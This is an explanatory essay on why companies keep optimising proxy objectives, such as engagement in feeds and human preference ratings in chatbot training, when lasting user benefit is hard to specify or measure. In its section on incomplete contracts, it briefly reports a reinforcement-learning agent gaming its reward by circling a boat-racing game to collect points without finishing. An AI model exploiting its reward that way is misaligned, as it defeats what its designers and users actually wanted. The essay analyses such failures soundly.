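# Why proxy objectives persist when a better target is hard to specify

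## What is a proxy objective, and where does it sit in a feed or a chatbot?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an organisation optimises in place of the outcome it wants. That outcome is the target, whether or not anyone can measure it. For example, a school that wants educated pupils works towards exam results, and a hospital that wants patients to recover works towards shorter stays. Consumer software companies like to name lasting benefit to the user as their target, and their proxies are events that a server can record, such as a click, a minute of watched video, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply.

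A recommender system is software that picks and orders the posts, videos or songs in a feed such as Facebook's or TikTok's. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes replies to what a user types. Engineers build both with machine learning, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model to improve some number. "Lasting benefit" is not a number, so somebody has to choose one to use instead.

Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which in its general form is that a measure stops being a good guide once people start optimising it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in a 1975 article on monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. A click, for example, is fair evidence of interest until a site ranks by clicks. Publishers then write headlines to attract clicks, and each click becomes weaker evidence of interest. Engineers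 at the large platforms know this, but the proxies still stay in use for years.

### How a feed ranks items

The usual proxy in a feed is engagement, meaning what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. Retention is whether the user comes back, which companies usually count as daily or monthly active users. A user can comment all evening and still delete the app the next morning. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two because engagement is a property of an item, while retention is a property of a person. The paper grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms.

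*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a major practical advantage of engagement. A company may care about revenue, contented users or civic life, but none of those helps a program decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement can guide that choice because users react, or don't, to each post within seconds.

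Facebook (2021) published an unusually full account of the procedure. Each user has, on average, more than 1,000 candidate posts a day. A light model cuts these to about 500. Heavier models then estimate, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The estimates often disagree: a person may be likelier to like a friend's running video and likelier to share a news article. To get a single order, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

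$$V = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_k p_k$$

Here $V$ is the score of one post for one user, each $p$ is the predicted probability of one action, and each $w$ is the weight on that action. A final pass adjusts the order for variety, so the user does not see five videos in a row.

An invented example shows how much a post's score depends on the weights. A feed has three posts it could show a user named Maya. For each post, models have predicted how likely she is to like it, to comment on it, and to answer "yes" if asked whether it was worth her time. That question is an item-level survey, a question put to a user about one item. The three columns on the right give each post's score under different weights for like, comment and survey answer, in that order.

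| Post | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" | Weights 1, 5, 0 | Weights 1, 1, 0 | Weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | **0.84** |
| A guide to insulation grants | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| A row about a local councillor | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | **0.70** | 0.22 | 0.47 |

With comments weighted at five, the row comes first and the guide last. If the comment weight drops to one, the photo overtakes the row. Adding the survey answer moves the guide from a distant last to a close second, and the row to the bottom. The models' predictions about Maya are the same throughout, and only someone's decision about how much each action is worth has changed. The survey answer is also a proxy, because Maya might call the guide worth her time and never insulate anything.

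Facebook calls its overall aim "long-term value" and says it surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful, then uses their answers to set the weight of each prediction. Some predictions count against a post. In the formula Twitter made public, the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet "not interested", had a high weight, according to an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

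The basic design has lasted. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description the company updated in June 2026, a light model still chooses about 500 posts and a score ranks them. The listed predictions are now quite specific, such as whether the user will scroll past, open a video to full screen, look up who liked a post, or follow a link out of Facebook and stay away for a while. X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). A transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, now makes the predictions, but X says the final score is still a weighted combination of engagement probabilities.

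Feeds don't rank posts by engagement alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that the full formula often has hundreds of other terms, and that most platforms give real weight to measures of quality, such as scores for spam or toxicity. Narayanan acknowledges that the engagement calculation may be a small fraction of the code, but still treats it as the core logic.

### Four levels at which a company "maximises" something

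People who argue about whether Facebook "maximises engagement" often mean different things by the phrase. A company pursues objectives at several levels at once, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four.

| Level | What it decides | Period | Typical measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What executives and whole divisions answer for | Continuous | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content |
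| Team goal | Whether a team's work over the year paid off | 6–12 months, against a holdout | Change in items viewed, in daily active users, in quality |
| Launch metric | Whether a tested change goes out to everyone | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, in items viewed, in quality |
| Ranking formula | The order of one person's feed | Every time the feed loads | Predicted click, predicted quality |

The launch metric depends on the A/B test. A company gives a changed product to randomly chosen users, leaves the rest alone, and compares the two groups. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. A team may run many of these short tests in a year.

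A holdout measures longer-term effects. The company withholds a change, or a whole year's changes, from a group of users for months or years, then compares them with everyone else. Twitter kept one such group on a chronological feed starting in 2016. A 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that those users saw roughly 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. That is good evidence that ranking makes people look at more posts. It doesn't show whether ranking made them better off, because the number of posts viewed doesn't measure that.

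A company can change the objective at one level and leave it the same at another. Suppose the team that runs Maya's feed wants to replace the first set of weights with the last, which gives the survey answer more weight. One engineer could make this change to the ranking formula in an afternoon, but it has to go through a two-week test before release. If comments and items viewed are the launch metrics and both fall, the change never reaches Maya, even if the chief executive has spoken in favor of time well spent. Alternatively, a company may add survey answers to its ranking formula but keep judging the team by daily active users. Over the next year, the team may then adjust the new weights until they serve the old goal. An announcement that a platform has "changed its objective" therefore means little unless readers know which level changed.

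The table does not include lasting benefit to the user. The closest entry is quality, which here means a score given to an item regardless of who sees it. Each level stands in for something slower and vaguer above it: the predicted click for the click, two weeks of clicks for a year of visits, and a year of visits for revenue or a satisfied public. (Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for a short-run measurement that predicts a long-run effect.) Any of these links can be weak, and checking the others may not reveal it.

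### How a chatbot gets its objective

A chatbot starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. The resulting model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to be useful. In post-training, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies, some written by people and some by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely and lower-scoring kinds less likely.

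Nobody knows how to write down a formula that scores how good a reply is, so the scores come from people's recorded preferences, which Lambert calls "the proxy signal" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. The method relies on judging being easier than writing. A person who could not write a clear explanation of compound interest can usually tell which of two explanations is clearer. So a lab shows a rater two replies to the same prompt and asks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Before training, the lab commonly reduces the rating to a choice of A or B.

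From many thousands of such choices the lab trains a reward model, a second model whose only job is to score replies. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives reply A the score $r_A$ and reply B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

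$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, a prediction that 73 in 100 people will choose A. If 90 in 100 actually do, training widens the gap to about 2.2, where the formula gives 0.90. In practice most pairs get only one judgement or a few, so the reward model learns from the whole collection which features preferred replies share, and it may pick up features that no one meant to reward.

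The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so no particular score marks the point at which a reply becomes good. Lambert makes a similar point about the data, where the chosen reply is often only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. A reward model predicts which reply people would pick, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write replies that score higher on that prediction.

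Human comparisons are one of several sources of reward. For a sum or a piece of code, an automatic check can supply the score directly, which is called a verifiable reward. OpenAI says its signals are meant to assess whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It adds that the choice of signals and their relative weights affect how the trained model behaves. Maya's feed similarly combines several imperfect measurements using weights that somebody chose. But the feed computes its score each time the app opens, so new weights take effect at once. A chatbot's rewards are applied during training, and undoing their effects means training again or going back to an earlier model.

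### The same levels at an AI lab

A chatbot's reward signals correspond to a feed's ranking formula. In 2025, OpenAI described four checks on a new version of ChatGPT before launch: test sets that it treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is", hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and small A/B tests. The A/B tests compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

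OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is a public statement of the company's goal. It rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success in favour of whether users leave having done what they came to do. The same post then says that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is a measure of retention, and treats this as a sign of usefulness. It also says that the company expects users whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe long term.

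Public information is scarcest for team goals. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that in October 2025 OpenAI executives set out to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Any feed team would recognise this kind of numerical goal with a deadline. A long-run holdout, in which a group of users stays on an older model for months as a comparison, is harder to find, and OpenAI's account of its checks does not include one.

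The levels can be tightly connected, as when Meta used a retention metric to help pick the training signal for its assistant, Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes the choice between three buttons: thumbs up, thumbs down and a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Meta's researchers looked for the one most closely associated with retention, which they defined as a user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day of use. A thumbs-up share ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying. Love had a stronger association and became the basis of the reward model. The finding is a correlation, and people who already enjoy a product may both press hearts and return to it.

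### Measurement or incentives

One explanation for why these proxies last is that companies cannot measure anything better. Narayanan gives the example of a user who enjoys an app for six months and then decides that it has done them no good. The company made countless changes in those months, and without a separate six-month test of each, it cannot tell which one drove the user away. Lambert similarly argues that labs train on preference comparisons because nobody can write the real objective as a formula.

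The other explanation is that companies have a financial reason not to look for a better measure. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that platforms tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those numbers measure attention they can sell to advertisers. On this view, companies would not use a better measure even if they had one. Narayanan accepts that there is "certainly some truth" in the point about money but doubts that it is the full explanation.

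If measurement is the obstacle, a company that obtains a better measure should adopt it even if engagement falls, whereas if incentives are the obstacle, the company should adopt it when it raises retention or revenue and shelve or weaken it otherwise. Many cases will fit both explanations, because retention is both the most readily available evidence that a product is useful and a source of revenue. The informative cases are those in which a company had a better measure and using it would have reduced engagement or revenue.

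## Why is the better target hard to write down?

Discovering that click counts are misleading doesn't tell a company what to count instead. Similarly, the head of a school may know that pupils are cramming for exams but have no measure of curiosity to replace exam marks. Economists studied this problem before recommender systems were common, and computer scientists have since defined it more precisely. In some of their models, a company with entirely good intentions still ends up with a bad proxy, which matters when deciding whether measurement or incentives explain the problem.

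### Strong rewards for the measurable part of a job

The main example in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) comes from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and drill whatever the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the opponents can be right even when the tests are perfectly accurate about what they cover. When a job has several parts, pay affects how a worker divides attention among them as well as how hard the worker tries overall.

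Their simplest proof concerns a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care, courtesy or good advice. The model assumes that the builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, that an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and that a job done with no care is worth nothing. On a flat fee, the builder is willing to divide those hours as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, only the hours spent on speed earn extra, so the builder moves every hour to speed. The job is then worth nothing, so the best contract has no bonus.

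Those assumptions are strong, and the conclusion is weaker without them. If drilling basic skills also made it easier to teach thinking, a bonus for test scores would help both. But the general result is that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for attention.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay for something other than the employer's actual objective. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result even when the worker doesn't mind risk, and the size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. For example, writers at a news site that pays per click put a lot of work into headlines, whether or not the articles are worth reading.

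Employers can get round this by paying a flat wage and relying on the worker's judgement. They can also split the job, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and someone else does the rest. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) considers managers who already care about the poorly measured goal. A company can safely give such managers strong rewards for profit, because the rewards offset their leaning towards the mission. A large profit bonus is therefore poor evidence that a company has given up on its mission.

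These remedies work on people, but a ranking formula with every weight set to zero can't order posts, and a chatbot that gets the same reward for every reply learns nothing from it. The engineers who tune the formula are employees, though, and a team judged by the number of items viewed has little reason to work on anything else.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

A screen holds only so many posts, and a user has only so much time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models limits of this kind. It describes the world by attributes $s_1, \dots, s_L$. People want more of each, so true value $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The resource cost $C(s)$ also rises with every attribute and must stay at or below zero, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $k$ also has a lowest possible level, $m_k$. The designer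 gives the optimiser a proxy that includes fewer than $L$ of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The value, cost and proxy functions are all continuous.

The basic theorem is that if the optimiser settles at a final state $s^*$, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum:

$$s^*_k = m_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

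For example, a user might have ten hours a month for a video site and spend $a$ of them on entertainment and $b$ on tutorials. The true value of the month is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The site's proxy counts only $a$.

| Entertainment, $a$ (the proxy) | Tutorials, $b$ | True value, $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
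| 5 | 5 | **4.47** |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

As entertainment goes from two hours to five, true value rises from 4.24 to 4.47. A team that compared its proxy with true value over this range would see both rise and have good reason to trust the proxy. By eight hours the gain is gone, and at ten true value is down to 3.16. The last hour alone lowers it by 0.84, more than three times the earlier gain. The proxy still rises by exactly one for every hour moved to entertainment, so its graph doesn't show where the site should have stopped.

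The damage here has a limit, because nobody can watch fewer than zero hours of tutorials. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of value, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that going too far in any direction leads somewhere impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this to hold. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. The paper's example is a feed that starts in date order or at random, with designers who care about advertising income, the quality of interactions, variety and the health of the community. Optimising a proxy that includes any two of the four eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

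The theorems describe optimisation carried to its limit. A company can't use them to work out how close its own feed is to that limit, and a feed still near the top row of the table would benefit from more optimisation. But they show why a proxy's good record so far is weak evidence about what happens next.

### Why nobody writes the full list

Designers can rarely avoid harmful omissions by putting everything that matters into the objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing reward functions with contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

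People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee every circumstance, because drafting more clauses costs more than it seems worth, and because no court could verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar reasons behind faulty rewards. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and its researchers didn't foresee that the boat would spin in circles collecting points and never finish the race. In other cases designers know what they want, but no known technique can train a system to do it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

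Contracts work tolerably well in spite of their gaps, because courts and custom supply the missing terms. Everyone understands about the hurricane. A ranking formula has no such backing and applies its weights to every post exactly as written. (Some AI labs now train chatbots on written principles, which leave more room for interpretation but can't cover everything either.)

Timing makes the better target harder to write down. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that a proxy that has to settle a competition today can't include information that arrives later. A journal would like to know whether a study will replicate, but it must decide whether to accept the study before anyone has tried to replicate it. Maya's feed has the same problem with the guide to insulation grants, because it has to pick a post now and nobody will know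 for a year whether she insulated her loft.

### What users do and what they would endorse

A company might try to avoid writing the list by inferring what users value from their choices, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this can fail even for a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be fairly confident that the guest would welcome a refill.

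Their model splits the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, and counts the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. Four quantities describe a visit:

- $v$ is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- $W$ is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
- $p$ is the "moreishness" of the content, the probability that an item triggers an impulse to carry on regardless.

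The user wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, then stays for a further $p/(1-p)$ on impulse and gets nothing from them. If $T$ is the expected length of a visit in items and $S$ is its expected net value,

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The user comes only if $S$ is not negative. With invented values of $v = 3$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give the following.

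| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit, $T$ | Net value, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third rows both double the length of the visit. An A/B test that measured only session length would score them equally, although one change doubles the value of the visit and the other halves it. In the last row, the visit is longest but worth nothing to the user, who would stop coming if the content became any more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a platform varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero net value. As moreishness increases, the platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user abruptly quits.

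The reflective side decides whether to visit, so return visits provide information that session length doesn't. They don't provide much, because the user in the third row still comes back even though the visit is worth a quarter as much as the one in the second row.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when one short video would have served them better, and a chatbot that spreads an answer over five messages would have the same fault. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, so engagement is a reasonable proxy for a feed that meets those conditions.

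The platform in this model gains nothing from wasted attention, but it still can't tell from people's behaviour what they would choose on reflection. A proxy can therefore be bad even without bad incentives. The paper allows that bad incentives may still cause much of what goes wrong at real companies. It also assumes that people's reflective side is always right, and someone who enjoys an aimless evening of videos might disagree.

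### Asking people instead

If behaviour is ambiguous, a company can survey its users. Surveys are costly and noisy, and the answers also depend on which question the company chooses. Participants in the platform workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues had often seen answers differ significantly when users were asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger other people. The same was true of "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A larger sample would not close these gaps, because the questions measure different things. Someone has to decide whether the target is what a user likes or what that user thinks is good for everybody.

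The answer options also matter. Several participants said it is hard to get people to choose anything except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice the question doesn't separate posts that were somewhat worth it from posts that were very worth it. YouTube dealt with this in one survey by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

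Several platforms experimented with wording until they found questions whose answers agreed with the quality scores they already had. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. This is sensible in that a question whose answers agree with no known sign of quality may be a bad question. But a survey chosen because it agrees with existing scores can't independently check them. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision about which posts to demote.

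People also differ in what is good for them. Diet videos are harmless to many viewers but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. An average can hide this, because a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Workshop participants disagreed about how often that happens. Those from several platforms had frequently seen large differences by country, age or frequency of use, while others thought most ranking changes had fairly similar proportional effects on everyone.

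Even if a platform knew each user's welfare perfectly, it would still have to decide how to combine them into one target. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on classic findings in welfare economics that there is no coherent way to combine people's assessments of their own welfare without a collective judgement about which values to pursue. A platform makes that judgement whenever it sets one formula for millions of users, and some of them will always have grounds to say the target is wrong.

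### When people forget that a measure is only a measure

All of this supposes that the people in charge remember what their proxy stands for, but accounting researchers have found that managers often lose sight of the goal behind a measure and act as though the measure were the goal. They call this "surrogation". In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers tend to do this, but less when their pay depends on several measures of the same goal (*Lost in translation*, 2012). They later found that taking part in choosing the strategy also reduces the tendency (*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, 2013).

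A manager who has substituted the measure for the goal sees nothing missing, and so has no reason to look for a better measure. The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, knows that curiosity matters but drills for the test because of the pay. The experiments were about business strategy, so applying them to feeds is an extrapolation. Still, an engineer who joins a team with a daily-active-users target may well have had no part in deciding that daily use stands for usefulness.

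John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that proxy failure, the pattern behind Goodhart's law, is a risk in any system that pursues goals by rewarding or selecting on an imperfect measure. They apply the idea to neuroscience, economics and ecology. One of their examples is the "cobra effect", named after the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed the snakes.

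If John and colleagues are right, a company that replaces clicks with survey scores should expect the scores to become a worse proxy too, as publishers learn how to get good ones. This is a reason not to wait for a perfect proxy, but it does little to justify any particular one. John and colleagues also note that the failure is often only partial, so a company can still prefer a proxy that fails less.

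In a published reply, *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, Fernández-Dols (2024) objects to describing proxies as successes or failures. He argues that most proxies are "impossible translations" of an abstract goal with several meanings into a measure that supposedly has one. "Lasting benefit to the user" is such a goal. It could mean pleasure, learning, health or time saved, and a company has to decide which it means before a statistician can help.

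### Improving on a proxy without a complete target

A company can tell that one feed is better than another without fully describing the best possible feed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this point within their model. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in true value per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest current sensitivities, and the optimiser doesn't waste resources, small increases in the proxy also increase true value. The designer can keep revising the proxy as conditions change.

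When the video site starts with two of its ten hours on entertainment, an extra hour of entertainment is worth about 0.35 and an extra hour of tutorials about 0.18, so it makes sense to count entertainment. The two values are equal at five hours each, and the guarantee ends there. If the site has already overshot to eight hours of entertainment, it should switch to counting tutorials. Choosing what to count in this way takes far less knowledge than writing the full formula for true value, but someone still has to check the omitted attribute from time to time, and the optimiser must move slowly enough for them to react. Parties to a contract do something similar when they deliberately leave terms open and plan to renegotiate once they know more.

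Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms can also use a small sample of survey answers to test whether engagement is currently a good guide, without making the answers the objective. If changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction, the platform can keep using its behavioural data, which is much more plentiful. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the platform might help people to stop.

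Partial measures have had measurable effects without anyone having to define lasting benefit. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12%. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that using light negative feedback, such as clicks on the small "x" in the corner of a post, raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%.

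Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show that a platform can sometimes raise users' welfare without measuring it. In their model, a platform shows two items at a time. Most users prefer popular items, but a small minority would benefit greatly from a niche type. If the minority is small enough, showing two popular items every time maximises engagement, but the platform never finds out who the minority are. If the platform instead begins with one item of each type, most users still have something popular to choose, so few of them leave, and users' choices gradually show who likes the niche items. The platform then goes back to popular items for everyone else.

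For a platform that gives the next interaction 99% of the weight of the current one, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises users' welfare by 53.4%. A platform that cares only about the current interaction would lose 10.6% of engagement and raise welfare by 29.3%. In a case like the patient platform's, difficulty with measurement would be a weak excuse for keeping the old policy. But the model assumes that users always choose the item that is best for them, which Kleinberg and colleagues reject. If that assumption is wrong, the policy could find people who can't stop eating an obscure kind of crisp as easily as it finds people who love an obscure kind of salad.

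## What does it cost to measure the better target?

Suppose the company that runs Maya's feed wants to improve whether people say, after six months, that the app has been good for them. Even with a survey question it trusts, the company would still have trouble telling whether a new set of ranking weights would raise the average answer. The answers come long after the launch decision, most of the variation in them has nothing to do with the feed, and most users never reply.

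### Delay

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months each. The participants agreed that companies care most about outcomes that take longer than this to appear. On social media, for example, half of a ranking change's eventual effect on daily active users takes about a month to appear.

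If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, with about 15% of it visible after one week and 88% after three months, a two-week test measures only a little over a quarter of it. Google found roughly this curve when it changed the number of adverts it showed.

Some effects are much slower. From June 2014 to April 2016, the music service Pandora played different numbers of audio adverts to nine groups of listeners and kept each person in the same group throughout. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million people. By the final month, each extra advert per hour had cut listening by about 2.1%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and a one-month test would have found only about a third of it.

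About 18% of the fall in listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or not at all. A team that measured session length would have missed most of the fall, even after the full 21 months.

While a test runs, engineers have to maintain the old version alongside the new one, and if the change is an improvement, some users go without it. A large, long test also takes up users whom other teams want for their own experiments.

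### Noise

A person's well-being depends on health, work and family as well as on the apps they use. When a company compares the average answers of two groups, chance differences in these other factors can hide the effect of the feed. Statisticians therefore express an effect as a fraction $d$ of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average.

With $n$ answers in each group, the difference between the two averages has a typical chance error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 times that error. For an 80% chance of passing this test, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the error. Setting $d = 2.8\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives a useful rule:

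$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2} \text{ answers per group}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 answers per group. Detecting an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many answers, so an effect of 0.005 takes 640,000 per group.

Effects on well-being seem to be among the more expensive to measure, because they are small. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations. The result is good evidence against a large effect, but the survey would probably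 have missed an effect of 0.005 standard deviations.

Effects that small could still matter. On a ten-point question whose answers have a standard deviation of two points, 0.005 standard deviations is a hundredth of a point. The average would move that much if one user in a hundred answered a point higher, which is ten million people on a service with a billion users. These experiments can also miss effects that reach everyone. If a ranking change leads publishers to write angrier headlines, for example, people in the holdout see those headlines too.

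Product changes shift people's answers to narrower questions more easily. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not measurably change. Satisfaction with the product itself is often hard to shift as well. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

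Delay makes the noise problem worse. If only a little over a quarter of an effect is visible after two weeks, detecting it then takes about 13 times as many survey answers as detecting the full effect later. A company can reduce that number by surveying the same people before and after a change. If each person's two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer roughly halves the number needed.

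### Sparsity

These figures are numbers of answers, and a company has to show many surveys to get each one. If one in a hundred people replies, getting 640,000 answers requires showing 64 million surveys, and a test with two groups needs twice that. A platform that ran 10,000 such tests a year would have to show about 1.3 trillion surveys, or more than 150 for every person on Earth. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, and a larger sample doesn't correct that.

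Other explicit feedback is scarce too. On most of the platforms in the earlier workshop, only a few per cent of people used any ranking control besides the follow button. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Chatbot users also leave most replies unrated.

Platforms deal with this by training a model on the answers they have and using it to predict everyone else's. One platform told the workshop that the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers was typically about 0.2, which means the predictions account for 4% of the variation in answers. If ratings and predictions were both normally distributed, the model would correctly predict which of two posts a user rated higher about 56% of the time. That slight advantage over chance may be useful across billions of choices, but each prediction is weak evidence of what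 any one user values.

A company needs far fewer survey answers if it measures many changes together. Suppose ten ranking changes each raise well-being by 0.005 standard deviations and their effects add up. Comparing users who get all ten changes with a holdout group that gets none then means detecting an effect of 0.05, which takes 6,400 answers per group. The cost of surveys is therefore a good reason not to use well-being as a launch metric, but it shouldn't stop a company from checking well-being once a year.

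### Why a flawed proxy can be the better guide

A team running an A/B test mainly wants to know whether a change makes things better or worse. It can judge this more reliably from a precise measurement of a proxy than from a noisy measurement of the outcome it cares about, at least in some cases.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, provide a way to calculate when this happens. Let $r$ be the correlation, across a company's tests, between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the target. Let $s$ be the proxy's signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the spread of true effects across tests divided by the typical chance error in one test. The correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the target is then

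$$\rho = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + 1/s^2}}$$

If effects and errors follow normal distributions centred on zero, the measurement points in the right direction with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Suppose the company can measure its target directly with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1. A direct measurement has $r = 1$, so $\rho$ is about 0.10 and the sign is right 53% of the time. Suppose clicks have a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, and true effects on clicks have a correlation of 0.6 with true effects on the target. Then $\rho$ for clicks is about 0.54 and the sign is right 68% of the time.

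| Users in the test | Right sign, using the target | Right sign, using the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 53% | **68%** |
| 10 times as many | 60% | **70%** |
| 100 times as many | **75%** | 70% |
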